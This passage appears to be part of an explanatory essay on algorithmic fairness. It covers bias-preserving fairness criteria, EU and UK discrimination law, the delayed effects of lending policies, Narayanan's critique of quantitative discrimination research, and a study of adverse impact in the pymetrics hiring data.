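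The assumption that errors are random is even harder to defend. In the clinic's original record, the 200 missing people were those who rarely saw a doctor, and a model can learn this pattern from the number of visits in their files. A model that copies the record then makes no errors when judged against it, so it satisfies equal opportunity, and adding that requirement changes nothing. Discrimination often follows such patterns, as when an employer underrates graduates of certain universities.

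The face experiment is an example of errors with a pattern, since all of the wrong outlines were too small. When half of the women's outlines were wrong, Parikh and colleagues found that penalties for violating equalized odds or demographic parity left the true gap at 5.6 to 5.8 points, no better than the 5.5 points without them. The gap shrank when the model learned a separate style of outline for each sex and then drew everyone in the style it had learned from the men's labels. With some adjustments to the training, this method reduced the gap to 0.5 points. When all of the women's outlines were wrong, it reduced the gap from 21 points to about 9. The method requires knowing which group has the better labels, and if every group's labels are biased, the model will draw everyone in a biased style.

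## When the record is accurate about unjust conditions

Suppose a lender's records are accurate and show that 500 of 1,000 borrowers in group A defaulted, compared with 200 of 1,000 in group B. Suppose also that banks once refused mortgages to group A's grandparents. Families that couldn't buy homes had less to pass on, so their grandchildren have smaller savings and are more likely to miss a payment if they lose a job. The earlier exclusion helps explain why more borrowers in group A defaulted.

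Better labels would not solve this problem. A clinic whose record leaves out sick patients can find the mistake by having doctors examine a sample, but this lender could check every file and find nothing to correct. A tool that predicted the defaults perfectly would pass equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration, but would still deny credit to many people in the group that earlier lenders shut out.

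An accurate record of injustice can be hard to distinguish from a false record. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a résumé-screening tool that Amazon was developing in 2017. Amazon had mostly hired men for technical jobs, and the tool marked down résumés that mentioned, for instance, a women's chess team. (Amazon says it never used the tool.) Managers may have turned down capable women, which would make the hiring record a poor measure of ability. But the record could be accurate if there were fewer suitable women among the applicants because other people had discouraged women from technical work.

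Mitchell and colleagues call these two problems statistical and societal bias, and Baumann calls them measurement and historical bias. They look much alike in the data because in both cases a feature or a label varies with the protected attribute. To tell them apart, an auditor has to know how the difference arose. To call a real difference a bias, the auditor also needs a moral view about which differences should not exist.

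### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020, the Covid-19 pandemic stopped pupils in England from sitting A-levels, the exams that largely decide university places. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to estimate the grades they would have got, partly to counter generous predictions by teachers. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) describes the case from press reports. The algorithm fitted each school's grades to its past results, so it capped the grade of a strong pupil at a school with weak results, while an equally strong pupil at a successful school could get a top grade. It raised grades at small private schools and lowered them at larger state schools, which have taught a larger share of Black, Asian and minority ethnic pupils.

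After a public outcry, the authorities raised grades to match the teachers' predictions. This dealt with the errors that the algorithm had introduced, but not with the unequal teaching, tutoring, money and help from parents that had given some schools weak results. Wachter and colleagues call the first problem technical bias and the second social bias.

If Ofqual's algorithm had given every pupil exactly the grade they would have earned in the exam, no pupil could have complained of a mistake, but the gaps between schools would have been as wide as in a normal year. If a grade is only meant to certify what a pupil has learned, an accurate grade seems right, and the proper complaint is about the schools. But a university that chose students by grade alone would carry the effects of unequal schooling into the next stage of their lives.

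### Criteria that a perfect copy of the record must pass

Wachter and colleagues propose sorting fairness criteria with a test based on a model that reproduces the labels exactly, so that Ŷ = Y for everyone. A criterion is bias-preserving if such a model always satisfies it, and bias-transforming if the model can fail it.

For equalized odds, replacing Ŷ with Y gives

P(Y = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

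Both sides equal 1, whatever the record contains. With Y = 0 as the condition, both sides equal 0. A perfect copy therefore always passes, and equalized odds is bias-preserving. So is calibration, because a perfect copy gives a score of 1 to everyone who has the outcome and 0 to everyone else. For demographic parity, the same substitution gives

P(Y = 1 | G = A) = P(Y = 1 | G = B)

This holds only if the groups have equal base rates, which the lender's groups do not, so demographic parity is bias-transforming.

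Wachter and colleagues applied the test to 20 criteria from a 2018 survey and counted 13 as bias-preserving. Eleven of these always pass, including predictive parity and equal opportunity. The other two, fairness through unawareness and a rule that changing only the protected attribute must not change the prediction, count only if a model can predict perfectly without using that attribute. The seven bias-transforming criteria include individual fairness and counterfactual fairness. (An appendix swaps the formulas for predictive parity and equal opportunity, but this doesn't affect the count because a perfect copy passes both.)

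By their own criteria, both ProPublica and the developer of COMPAS would have had to accept a tool that predicted every new arrest correctly, no matter how much poverty or policing contributed to those arrests. Their criteria differ on how errors should be distributed, and neither tests whether the recorded outcome is a fair basis for the decision.

The names of the two categories overstate what the test can show. Equalized odds is a form of conditional demographic parity, with the label as the condition. A lender could choose a condition closely related to default, such as savings, and use a "bias-transforming" criterion to justify nearly the same refusals. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that developers may pick whichever condition suits them. They see the advantage in having to pick one, because under equalized odds the condition is already set and nobody has to discuss it. They want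 developers to publish the condition along with summary statistics, so the people affected can challenge it.

They also don't want to abandon the bias-preserving criteria. An engineer can use these criteria to find errors that a model has added, and the criteria are enough when the truth is known exactly and raises no question of injustice, as with a biopsy result.

### Two assumptions about gaps between groups

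The choice of criterion depends partly on what people believe about the gap. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian distinguish the qualities on which someone would ideally base a decision, such as an applicant's diligence, from the data that stand in for them, such as school grades. They call the first the construct space and the second the observed space. A decision is fair, on their definition, if people who are close together in the construct space get similar results. Nobody can see that space, so nobody can guarantee fairness without an assumption about it. They describe two:

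- "What you see is what you get": the distance between any two people in the data is almost the same as the real distance between them.
- "We're all equal": the groups have almost the same distribution of the qualities that matter.

Friedler and colleagues prove that each assumption supports a different kind of rule. If the data can be trusted, a college can be fair by treating applicants with similar data similarly. If the groups are equal, it can avoid discrimination by giving each group the same distribution of results. Each rule fails under the other assumption.

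Suppose applicants from group A score 100 points lower on average than applicants from group B. Badly designed questions account for 60 of those points, and the other 40 reflect a real difference in preparation. A college that trusts the scores puts group A's applicants at an undeserved disadvantage of 60 points. If it instead assumes the groups are equally prepared and adds 100 points to group A's scores, it overcorrects by 40.

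Whether those 40 points are a mistake depends on how the college understands "we're all equal". The phrase may mean that the groups are alike and any gap in the data is a distortion. Friedler and colleagues also allow another reading, in which the groups do differ, but a decision-maker should treat them as equal because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. The mathematics is the same under both readings, but a lender with accurate records cannot call the gap a distortion. It can defend equal approval rates only on the second reading, which is a view about justice.

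Baumann describes a related view from Hertweck and colleagues, that the groups had equal potential but unequal treatment during their lives led to unequal ability. Friedler and colleagues cite the economist John Roemer, who holds that people should answer for their own choices and effort, but not for the circumstances of their birth or for bad luck. The age at which people should stop being excused for their circumstances also matters. Someone who puts that age after university will want colleges to even out differences, while someone who puts it before university will want them to reward achievement.

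The table extends this analysis to the main criteria, drawing also on the assumptions that Weerts and colleagues find in them.

| Criterion | Must a perfect copy of the labels pass? | What someone who relies on it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Yes | The recorded outcome is an acceptable reason for unequal decisions |
| Calibration | Yes | The recorded outcome is the right thing to estimate |
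| Demographic parity | No | The groups are alike, or deserve the same treatment as if they were |
| Conditional demographic parity | No | Only differences in the chosen condition can justify a gap |
| Counterfactual fairness | No | Nothing that the protected attribute causes should affect the result |
| Individual fairness | No | The distance measure reflects the differences that matter |

Calibration is a weaker commitment than equalized odds because it concerns what a score means, not who gets what. An agency can use calibrated scores to direct help to the people an injustice has left worst off.

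### Formal and substantive equality

Supporters of changing the pattern argue that equal treatment is not enough for people who start from unequal positions. In a 1965 speech, US President Lyndon Johnson compared equal treatment alone to freeing a man from years in chains, bringing him to the starting line of a race and calling the contest fair. Formal equality is the legal term for treating like cases alike without regard to race or sex. Substantive equality also requires institutions to take account of the disadvantages people face.

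Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, mainly through its ban on indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. For example, a police force that requires recruits to be at least 1.70 metres tall excludes most women. Even if the force measures applicants accurately, it has to show that the job requires that height.

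Pay negotiations are closer to the lender's problem. An employer who bases a new recruit's pay on her previous salary uses an accurate figure, but if women earned less in their previous jobs because of discrimination, the new employer continues that discrimination. Weerts and colleagues think this practice could count as indirect discrimination. EU law sometimes goes further and forbids any use of a true difference between groups. Insurers could use sex to set premiums until a European Court of Justice ruling took effect in 2012.

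Wachter and colleagues conclude from this that if a company uses a bias-preserving criterion to make decisions in a field with known, unjustified inequality, its results may be enough to raise a presumption of discrimination. The company then has to justify them. It may struggle to prove that its method was necessary, because a bias-transforming criterion might have served the same aim with less harm. Wachter and colleagues claim only that bias-preserving criteria carry an avoidable legal risk, not that they are illegal.

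A lender has a better answer than this argument suggests. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, examine UK law, which developed alongside EU law and is still close to it. They point out that it recognises real differences between groups and that courts accept getting loans repaid as a legitimate aim. They would judge a model by its estimation error, ε, which is the predicted probability of an outcome minus the true probability. Their criterion is

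E[ε | protected attribute, legitimate features] = E[ε | legitimate features]

This requires the average error to be the same for every group among people with the same legitimate features. If members of group A really are more likely to default, a lender may predict that, but may not exaggerate the difference. Sargeant and Magnusson think that forcing the predictions to be equal could harm the group the law protects and would itself probably be unlawful.

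A perfect model passes their criterion, so it too preserves an accurate record. The criterion also depends on a true probability that nobody can observe. As the height rule shows, an accurate prediction does not settle the legal question. The lender still has to show that refusing people was a proportionate way to protect its money, and that no alternative, such as offering smaller loans, would have been less harmful.

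### Why courts do not use a single criterion

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) argues that judges in Europe decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a gap matters and what evidence counts. It proposes a measure based on conditional demographic parity as standard evidence for judges, not as a definition of discrimination. Weerts and colleagues are more sceptical of translating law into metrics, and say that no single criterion or threshold can stand in for legal compliance.

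They discuss two cases that show why. In *Seymour-Smith*, employees needed two years' service to claim compensation for dismissal, and 77.4% of men but only 68.9% of women met the condition. The European Court of Justice did not think these figures, on their face, showed that a considerably smaller percentage of women than men met it. *YS v NK* concerned a cut to large pensions that affected more men than women. The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, saw no real disadvantage to men as a group, because more men had large pensions only as a result of an existing inequality in their favour.

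Demographic parity cannot capture this reasoning because it treats a ten-point gap against men the same as a ten-point gap against women, while the Advocate General considered whether the measure made an existing inequality worse. That approach is closer to substantive equality than any equation between two rates. But judges do not apply substantive equality consistently, as Weerts and colleagues also observe, so a developer cannot easily predict their decisions. EU equality directives also leave out some kinds of disadvantage, including low income, so a tool that treats poor people badly may break no rule unless the harm also falls on a protected group.

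### The costs of changing the pattern

Equal approval rates can hurt the people they are meant to help. Consider the perfect tool again, with 500 people in group A who would repay and 800 in group B. A lender that wants equal rates has these options, among others:

| Approval rate in both groups | Extra loans in group A that end in default | Reliable borrowers refused in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 300 | 0 |
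| 65% | 150 | 150 |
| 50% | 0 | 300 |

Wachter and colleagues concede that if past injustice has lowered people's pay, lending to them without considering whether they can repay may drive more of them into bankruptcy and widen the inequality.

The last row is a case of levelling down, since group B loses loans and group A gains none. EU case law does not allow this, at least as a remedy for discrimination. Weerts and colleagues cite the *Cresco* case, about a law that gave a religious holiday only to some workers. The court held that an employer could not withdraw the holiday from those workers and had to extend it to everybody. In *Milkova*, it said this duty lasts until new measures restore equal treatment. Extending the benefit is not always possible or helpful, since a university with 100 places cannot admit everyone and a loan that ends in bankruptcy does not benefit the borrower.

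Bias-preserving criteria can lead to perverse choices too. Baumann and colleagues worked out the most profitable way to satisfy predictive parity among approved borrowers. If the smaller group would otherwise have the higher repayment rate, the lender may profit most by lowering that rate, refusing the group's most reliable applicants and approving its least reliable ones.

Anti-discrimination law also restricts how a lender may close a gap. The simplest method is a lower threshold for group A, but that treats people differently because of their race. In the UK this is direct discrimination, even if the lender means well. Statutes make some exceptions, such as for age in financial services. Sargeant and Magnusson note that UK law does not generally forbid a company to know or consider a protected attribute, so a lender may be able to use race to make its predictions more accurate if nobody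 is treated less favourably as a result. In the EU, the Court of Justice has accepted flexible quotas in employment but not automatic ones, and equality law permits but does not require such measures. A tool that applies a fixed adjustment to every member of a group looks more like an automatic quota.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues argue that decision-makers should weigh the consequences of each policy directly instead of imposing a formal criterion. In their college admissions example, enforcing popular fairness criteria produces a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than the college could have had by deciding how much it valued diversity and preparation and choosing students accordingly.

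This approach helps explain why the right pattern can depend on the decision. Baumann helped Allegheny County in Pennsylvania build a system for offering rental assistance. If 50% of one group and 20% of another would lose their homes without help, equal selection rates would take help away from the group in greater need. In lending, the same base rates might justify taking some extra risk on group A. But weighing consequences does not avoid the moral dispute, because somebody has to decide how much a loan to a member of an excluded group is worth. It also requires knowing what the consequences will be.

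### What happens after the decision

Most fairness research compares policies on a fixed set of past records. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), by Liu and colleagues, introduced a simple model of how a lending policy later affects borrowers. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. The model tracks Δμ, the change in a group's average score after one round of lending. The group improves if Δμ is positive, stagnates if it is zero, and declines if it is negative.

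Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan to someone with repayment probability p then changes their score by 50p − 100(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above two thirds. As in the earlier bank example, a default costs the lender six times what a repaid loan earns, so the lender makes money on average only if p is above 86%. Among 1,000 applicants from a disadvantaged group, 400 have a repayment probability of 90%, 300 have 75% and 300 have 25%.

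| Applicants approved | Approval rate | Average change in the group's scores | Lender's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with 90% | 40% | +14 points | 120 |
| Those with 90% or 75% | 70% | +18 points | −105 |
| Everyone | 100% | −1 point | −1,380 |

Demographic parity helps the disadvantaged group, at the lender's expense, if the lender approves 70% of the other group. If the lender approves nearly all of the other group, the disadvantaged group ends up slightly worse off than if nobody had got a loan. The approval rates alone are not enough to predict which will happen. Liu and colleagues conclude that intuition may be a poor guide to the long-run effects of fairness constraints. As an alternative, they discuss raising the group's scores as much as possible while limiting the lender's losses.

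*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that addresses this concern. The user defines fairness by a model's later effects, and the method keeps the probability of returning an unfair model below a limit the user chooses. With enough data, it will find a fair model if one exists. The guarantee depends on the quality of the user's information about how past decisions affected people, and a lender may not have followed its borrowers for long enough to know.

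Baumann's simulations generated artificial data with known kinds of bias. Adjusting a model's scores after training could counter several of them, sometimes with no loss of accuracy, but it could not correct for a badly measured target. Demographic parity tended to reduce accuracy the most. Where the bias is historical, a successful adjustment makes the decisions satisfy the chosen criterion but does not give anyone in group A more savings.

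Decisions can change people's circumstances, though, and then a fairer policy may eventually cost the lender nothing. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study lenders who choose a policy by minimising

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

on past data, where λ is the weight they give to fairness. On those data, a higher λ can reduce unfairness only by raising the lender's loss. The researchers then evaluate each policy on the population that it creates.

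The result depends on borrowers at the break-even point, where the lender makes no profit or loss on average. In the example above, these borrowers have an 86% chance of repaying, and a loan raises their score by about 29 points on average. A lender that approves slightly more people like them loses almost nothing now, and they are more reliable customers when they return. If unfairness means the burden on the worse-off group, and lending to its members at the break-even point makes them less costly to the lender than refusing them would, giving fairness too little weight is worse for both the lender and the group. If unfairness means the gap between the groups, the policy may refuse more people in the better-off group, so the lender's gains on one group must also outweigh its losses on the other for the result to hold. In experiments with FICO credit-score data, small weights on fairness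 also did worse than larger ones when refusing an applicant cost the lender nothing.

These results assume a single score and a simple rule for how loans change it. If a lender measures its success by counting wrong predictions instead of profits, its results can improve because borrowers are doing worse. When someone has a 50% chance of repaying, the lender will be wrong half the time whatever it predicts. If that person gets a loan, defaults and drops to a 10% chance of repaying, the lender can refuse the next application and be right nine times out of ten.

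## What comparisons taken at one moment leave out

Most fairness tests use a snapshot dataset, which records one system at one point in time. An auditor with one employer's decisions from one year can't see what happened to the applicants before they applied or afterwards. In *The limits of the quantitative approach to discrimination*, Narayanan (2022), a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of the textbook that contains *Classification*, counts this among seven reasons why researchers who rely on numbers often overlook discrimination. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS had impressed him because it quantified discrimination, but he came to see it as a rare exception. He still does quantitative research and thinks most of the seven problems come from how people use the methods rather than the methods themselves.

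### Who has to prove discrimination

In 2022 about 1% of chief executives at Fortune 500 companies were Black, compared with about 7% of those companies' workforce. A researcher testing whether discrimination explains the difference starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that stands unless the data contradict it. Researchers almost always choose "no discrimination", so anyone who suspects discrimination has to prove it separately for each company.

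Narayanan objects that nothing in science requires this choice. When the first Covid-19 variants spread, some scientists said there was no evidence that vaccines worked against them, while others said there was no evidence that vaccines worked any less well. Both statements fitted the data, but the first gave people a reason to skip the vaccine and the second a reason to get it. Given how much evidence of racial discrimination exists elsewhere, he argues, a researcher could likewise presume that a large disparity is due to discrimination until somebody shows otherwise.

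US courts already divide the burden of proof. A worker must first show that an employer's practice produces a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice serves a business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer could have met the same need in a less discriminatory way.

If researchers assumed discrimination until the data ruled it out, those with too little data would find discrimination everywhere instead of nowhere. Reporting the range of gaps that fit the data is a less drastic remedy. If a study estimates a gap of 2 percentage points with a margin of error of 5, the data are consistent with both no gap and a gap of 7 points. A reader who sees that range is less likely to mistake weak evidence for evidence of equal treatment.

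### A small bias repeated eighty times

Narayanan uses the chief executives to show how much a test could miss. Suppose it takes 20 years of good quarterly reviews to reach the top, which makes 80 reviews, and managers rate white employees 2.5% higher each time than Black employees who do equally good work. If the advantages multiply, the total is

1.025⁸⁰ ≈ 7.2

This is roughly the gap between 7% and 1%. With two reviews a year, a 5% bias has nearly the same effect, since 1.05⁴⁰ ≈ 7.0.

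He estimates that a researcher would need tens of thousands of reviews to measure a 2.5% bias with any confidence, and a rough calculation supports him. If ratings average 4 points with a standard deviation of 1, and 7% of the reviews concern Black employees, a researcher would need about 12,000 reviews for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points, or 2.5% of the average. The number would be higher if many of the reviews were of the same people.

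A company with 50,000 employees collects four times that many reviews every quarter, so the effect of a bias this small could be detected statistically. But outsiders rarely see the reviews, and even the company would learn only that the ratings differ. To show that its managers are biased, it would also need a measure of performance that doesn't come from the managers.

The sevenfold result is sensitive to the assumptions:

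| Bias in favour of white employees | How it accumulates | Advantage after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% in all 80 reviews | Multiplies | 7.2 times |
| 2.5% in all 80 reviews | Adds | 3 times |
| 2.5% in 40 of the 80 reviews | Multiplies | 2.7 times |
| 1% in all 80 reviews | Multiplies | 2.2 times |
| 4% in all 80 reviews | Multiplies | 23 times |

The hardest assumption to defend is that the advantages multiply. Someone who scores 2.5% higher in every review has an average that is 2.5% higher after 20 years, not seven times higher. The advantage compounds only if every review changes a person's chance of remaining a candidate. If only five promotions matter, white employees would need an advantage of nearly 50% at each one for it to compound to a factor of seven, and a researcher could detect an advantage that large with far less data.

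The bias may not stay constant either. Black employees who advance despite biased reviews would tend to be better than their white colleagues at the same level, which could narrow the gap in later rounds. Some companies hire their chief executives from outside. Today's chief executives started work decades ago, when the share of Black employees may have been different, so 7% may be the wrong starting point.

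But a small bias can produce a large gap at the top without any compounding. Suppose employees' long-run average ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and only people above a certain mark can become chief executive. If one white employee in 1,000 is above the mark, a bias of 0.1 points against equally good Black employees leaves about one in 6,000 of them above it. The 2.5% figure is therefore best read as an illustration, but Narayanan's formula isn't needed to support the claim behind it, that biases too small to notice can add up to a very unequal result.

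### Who collects the data

A test of any single round of reviews in this example would find almost nothing wrong. Researchers could follow people for longer, but they seldom collect their own data. Narayanan says most senior quantitative researchers, including himself, advise students to choose questions that suit existing datasets. Those datasets rarely record what people went through earlier, so researchers look for discrimination in separate decisions and miss how institutions pass on inequality from one stage to the next.

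Following people over time is slow. The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing study has followed disadvantaged children and their families for over 20 years. It took researchers tens of thousands of hours and covers only thousands of families, far fewer people than a commercial dataset. Historical records can reach back further. The average Black American today has about a sixth of the wealth of the average white American. Ellora Derenoncourt and colleagues assembled wealth records going back to the end of slavery and traced this gap to unequal starting points and unequal opportunities since. A lender's file would include an applicant's savings but not this history.

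The organisation under suspicion often supplies the data. When critics complained that technology companies employed few women and few Black engineers, the companies published figures for their whole workforce. These figures combined engineers, who are among the best-paid staff, with everyone else, so they were of little use in assessing the complaint. Narayanan also describes how Uber asked him to test whether someone could identify people from its trip records. The project fell through, and he later concluded that the company had wanted evidence of privacy risks to help it withhold the same records from regulators.

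### The Uber pay study

Narayanan's main example of these problems is a study of Uber drivers, *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2021). The researchers, several of whom worked for Uber, examined the earnings of more than a million drivers in the United States. They found that women earned about 7% less per hour than men, and attributed the whole gap to three factors: experience on the platform, where drivers work, and how fast they drive.

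There are good reasons to control for each of these. Drivers learn by doing, so experienced drivers earn more. Some areas are more profitable, and a faster driver can complete more trips in an hour. Uber also assigns drivers automatically, so a rider cannot pick a man over a woman, although a rider could cancel after seeing a woman's name. Cook and colleagues considered that possibility and concluded that discrimination by riders or by Uber's algorithm did not explain the gap. They answered the fairly specific question of whether women earn less for the same driving.

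Narayanan thinks this is too narrow. He says the paper mentions only in passing that women were 2.7 times as likely as men to leave the platform, and he would expect discrimination by riders to show up first in who leaves. The three factors may also have causes of their own. Women may avoid some areas because they are unsafe, gain less experience because harassment drives them off the platform, and keep to the speed limit because riders would rate women who drive fast as aggressive.

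These explanations are plausible, but Narayanan offers no data for them. Cook and colleagues do allow for some of this in the published version, which attributes where people drive to "preferences and constraints", while the 2018 version he criticised mentioned only preferences. He also contrasts a 7% gap in pay with a 170% gap in leaving, which are different kinds of quantity. The gap in leaving depends on the period measured, which he does not give. If nearly all drivers eventually leave, the ratio approaches one over a long enough period. The difference in leaving is still important, and a study of hourly pay among active drivers cannot explain it.

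Whether it is reasonable to control for experience depends on why drivers left. Suppose new drivers earn $20 an hour and experienced drivers $23, whatever their sex. If 70% of the men are experienced but only 20% of the women, men average $22.10 and women $20.60, a gap of about 7%. The gap disappears when drivers with equal experience are compared. That comparison is reasonable if the women left because they found better jobs. But the earnings data would be identical if they left because riders harassed them, and then discrimination would have caused the difference in experience, so controlling for experience would remove the effect of discrimination from the measured gap.

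Choosing a legitimate condition in conditional demographic parity raises the same difficulty. Researchers can at least report the gap with and without the controls, as Cook and colleagues did, and explain why they consider each control legitimate. Experiments other than paired résumé tests can have this problem too. In a study of bargaining over car prices, Black and white testers wore the same clothes, so the study could not detect salespeople who discriminate by dress.

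The choice of controls also affects what people do about a gap. Someone who takes the three factors at face value might do nothing, or might advise women to drive faster. Narayanan calls such advice an intervention in the wrong place. If harassment and unsafe streets cause the differences in those factors, Uber and the police have more to change than the drivers do.

He concludes that researchers should stop trying to separate discrimination from inequality, because discrimination is how inequality perpetuates itself. That seems to go too far, because a pay gap caused by harassment needs a different remedy from one caused by where people live. When he complains about intervening in the wrong place, he himself assumes that someone can tell these causes apart.

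### Measures that come to define the problem

Narayanan estimates that a typical quantitative paper involves at least 10 to 20 subjective choices, such as which factors to hold constant, and that any of them could substantially change the paper's conclusions. Readers seldom see these choices, so they take the result as objective. He adds that computer scientists spent years looking for a single mathematical definition of fairness, although a proof can't settle a disagreement about values.

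Policymakers trust numbers more than other evidence, and over time they can come to confuse what researchers measure with what the measure is meant to capture. Narayanan's example is software that is supposed to predict job performance from a short video. In one experiment, a bookshelf in the background substantially changed the scores. In his experience, regulators mainly asked whether such tools selected fewer Black applicants than white ones. A tool that picked people at random would do well by that standard, even though it would turn away qualified people for no reason, give them no way to do better next time, and demean them.

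The question is still worth asking, since it can reveal a serious problem, but the answer depends on how the auditor groups the data.

### The four-fifths rule and New York's audits

The usual US test for unequal selection in hiring comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, and other federal agencies issued in 1978. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. A result below 0.8, or four fifths, suggests adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure disadvantages that group. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, also require the difference to be statistically significant:

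z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ) ≥ 1.96

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the combined selection rate. Suppose an employer selects 220 of 400 white applicants (55%) and 40 of 100 Black applicants (40%). The ratio is 0.73 and z is 2.7, so the procedure has adverse impact by this standard. If the employer instead selected 66 of 120 white applicants and 12 of 30 Black applicants, the ratio would be the same, but z would be only 1.5.

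The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. An employer that accepts 96% of one group and 80% of another has a ratio of 0.83 and passes, although it rejects the second group five times as often. An employer that accepts 5% and 3.5% has a ratio of 0.7 and fails, although the difference is only 1.5 percentage points.

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, made this kind of comparison a regular duty. Fortune (2026) describes it as the first legislation aimed directly at algorithmic hiring. Covered employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and they have published a summary of the results. The auditor reports ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool cannot strictly pass or fail. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that the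 law has had limited effect, partly because employers have discretion in deciding whether it applies to them.

They also point out a problem in the city's guidance. It describes a vendor that gives an auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge all the data before calculating the ratios. This invented example shows what can happen:

| Job | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Ratio |
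|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 360 of 600 (60%) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Sales | 180 of 300 (60%) | 165 of 300 (55%) | 0.92 |
| Finance | 60 of 100 (60%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0.58 |
| All jobs | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 0.93 |

An auditor who merged the jobs would find a ratio well above 0.8 and miss a large, statistically significant gap in finance. Merging can also make a gap appear, as in Berkeley's admission figures, where the gap for the whole university disappeared within departments.

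### Four million job applications

Bommasani and colleagues found this kind of masking in data supplied by pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics had agreed that it could not edit, restrict or veto the research.

Applicants played up to 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, trust and planning ability. For each employer's role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database based on how they played. The labels therefore depended on whom the employer had already hired. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and they made up 58.2% of applicants for the average position. The researchers treat the rest as rejected, since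 no employer could review thousands of applications by hand.

Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the rates for Black and white applicants, is 0.90. This agrees with an earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers, which found no differences that would prompt legal scrutiny.

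The 1978 guidelines, however, consider each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did so, the results were different:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
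| Extra recommendations if the software had treated them like the most selected group | 11,513 | 29,320 |

With hundreds of positions to test, some would look discriminatory by chance. The researchers corrected for this; without the correction, 17.6% of positions would show adverse impact on Black applicants. Merging positions within one occupation often hid the adverse impact. In computer and mathematical jobs, the aggregate ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which just passes the four-fifths rule, but one position in six had adverse impact.

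*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' Stanford HAI summary of the findings, illustrates the masking with a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. In the data, the masking seems to have come mostly from many jobs with small gaps diluting a few with large ones, as in the invented table above. Only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact on white applicants, and many more would have if the software had often strongly favoured other groups over them. The summary also gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to a position with adverse impact, but in the paper this is the share of applications.

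In June, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) brought the study to a wider audience and presented it as a case of tools passing audits. The reassuring result came from the vendor's own analysis of merged data, not from an audit under the New York law, though an auditor who followed the city's example would probably have reached the same conclusion.

About 60% of applicants in the study did not give their race. The data come from a single vendor, whose games differ from the résumé screening that many other companies use. The researchers had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so they don't know whether the models chose good candidates or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers as well. Under US law, adverse impact can start an investigation, but it does not by itself make a practice illegal.

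Testing each position separately means working with smaller samples. The researchers excluded any position where fewer than 30 applicants had given their race, and even above that number a test will miss many real gaps. An auditor has to choose between averages that hide gaps and samples too small to detect them. Reporting both the average and the result for each position, with the number of applicants for each, would at least show which problem applies.

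Even a perfect audit of each position would not show how often the same person is rejected from every position they apply to. Bommasani and colleagues could measure this because their data followed applicants from one employer to another. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any, and of those who applied to ten, 4% were not. Both rates are higher than they would be if decisions for different positions were independent. One reason is that pymetrics kept applicants' game results for 330 days and reused them, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

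The researchers then looked at the earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies. The share of applicants rejected by every company was about what you would expect if the companies had decided independently. The two datasets differ in many ways, including the kinds of job, so the comparison doesn't prove that sharing a vendor caused the pattern. No single employer could have discovered the pattern, since each one sees only its own rejections. The four-fifths rule wouldn't detect it either, unless the people rejected by every employer came mostly from one group.

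### The law in late 2026

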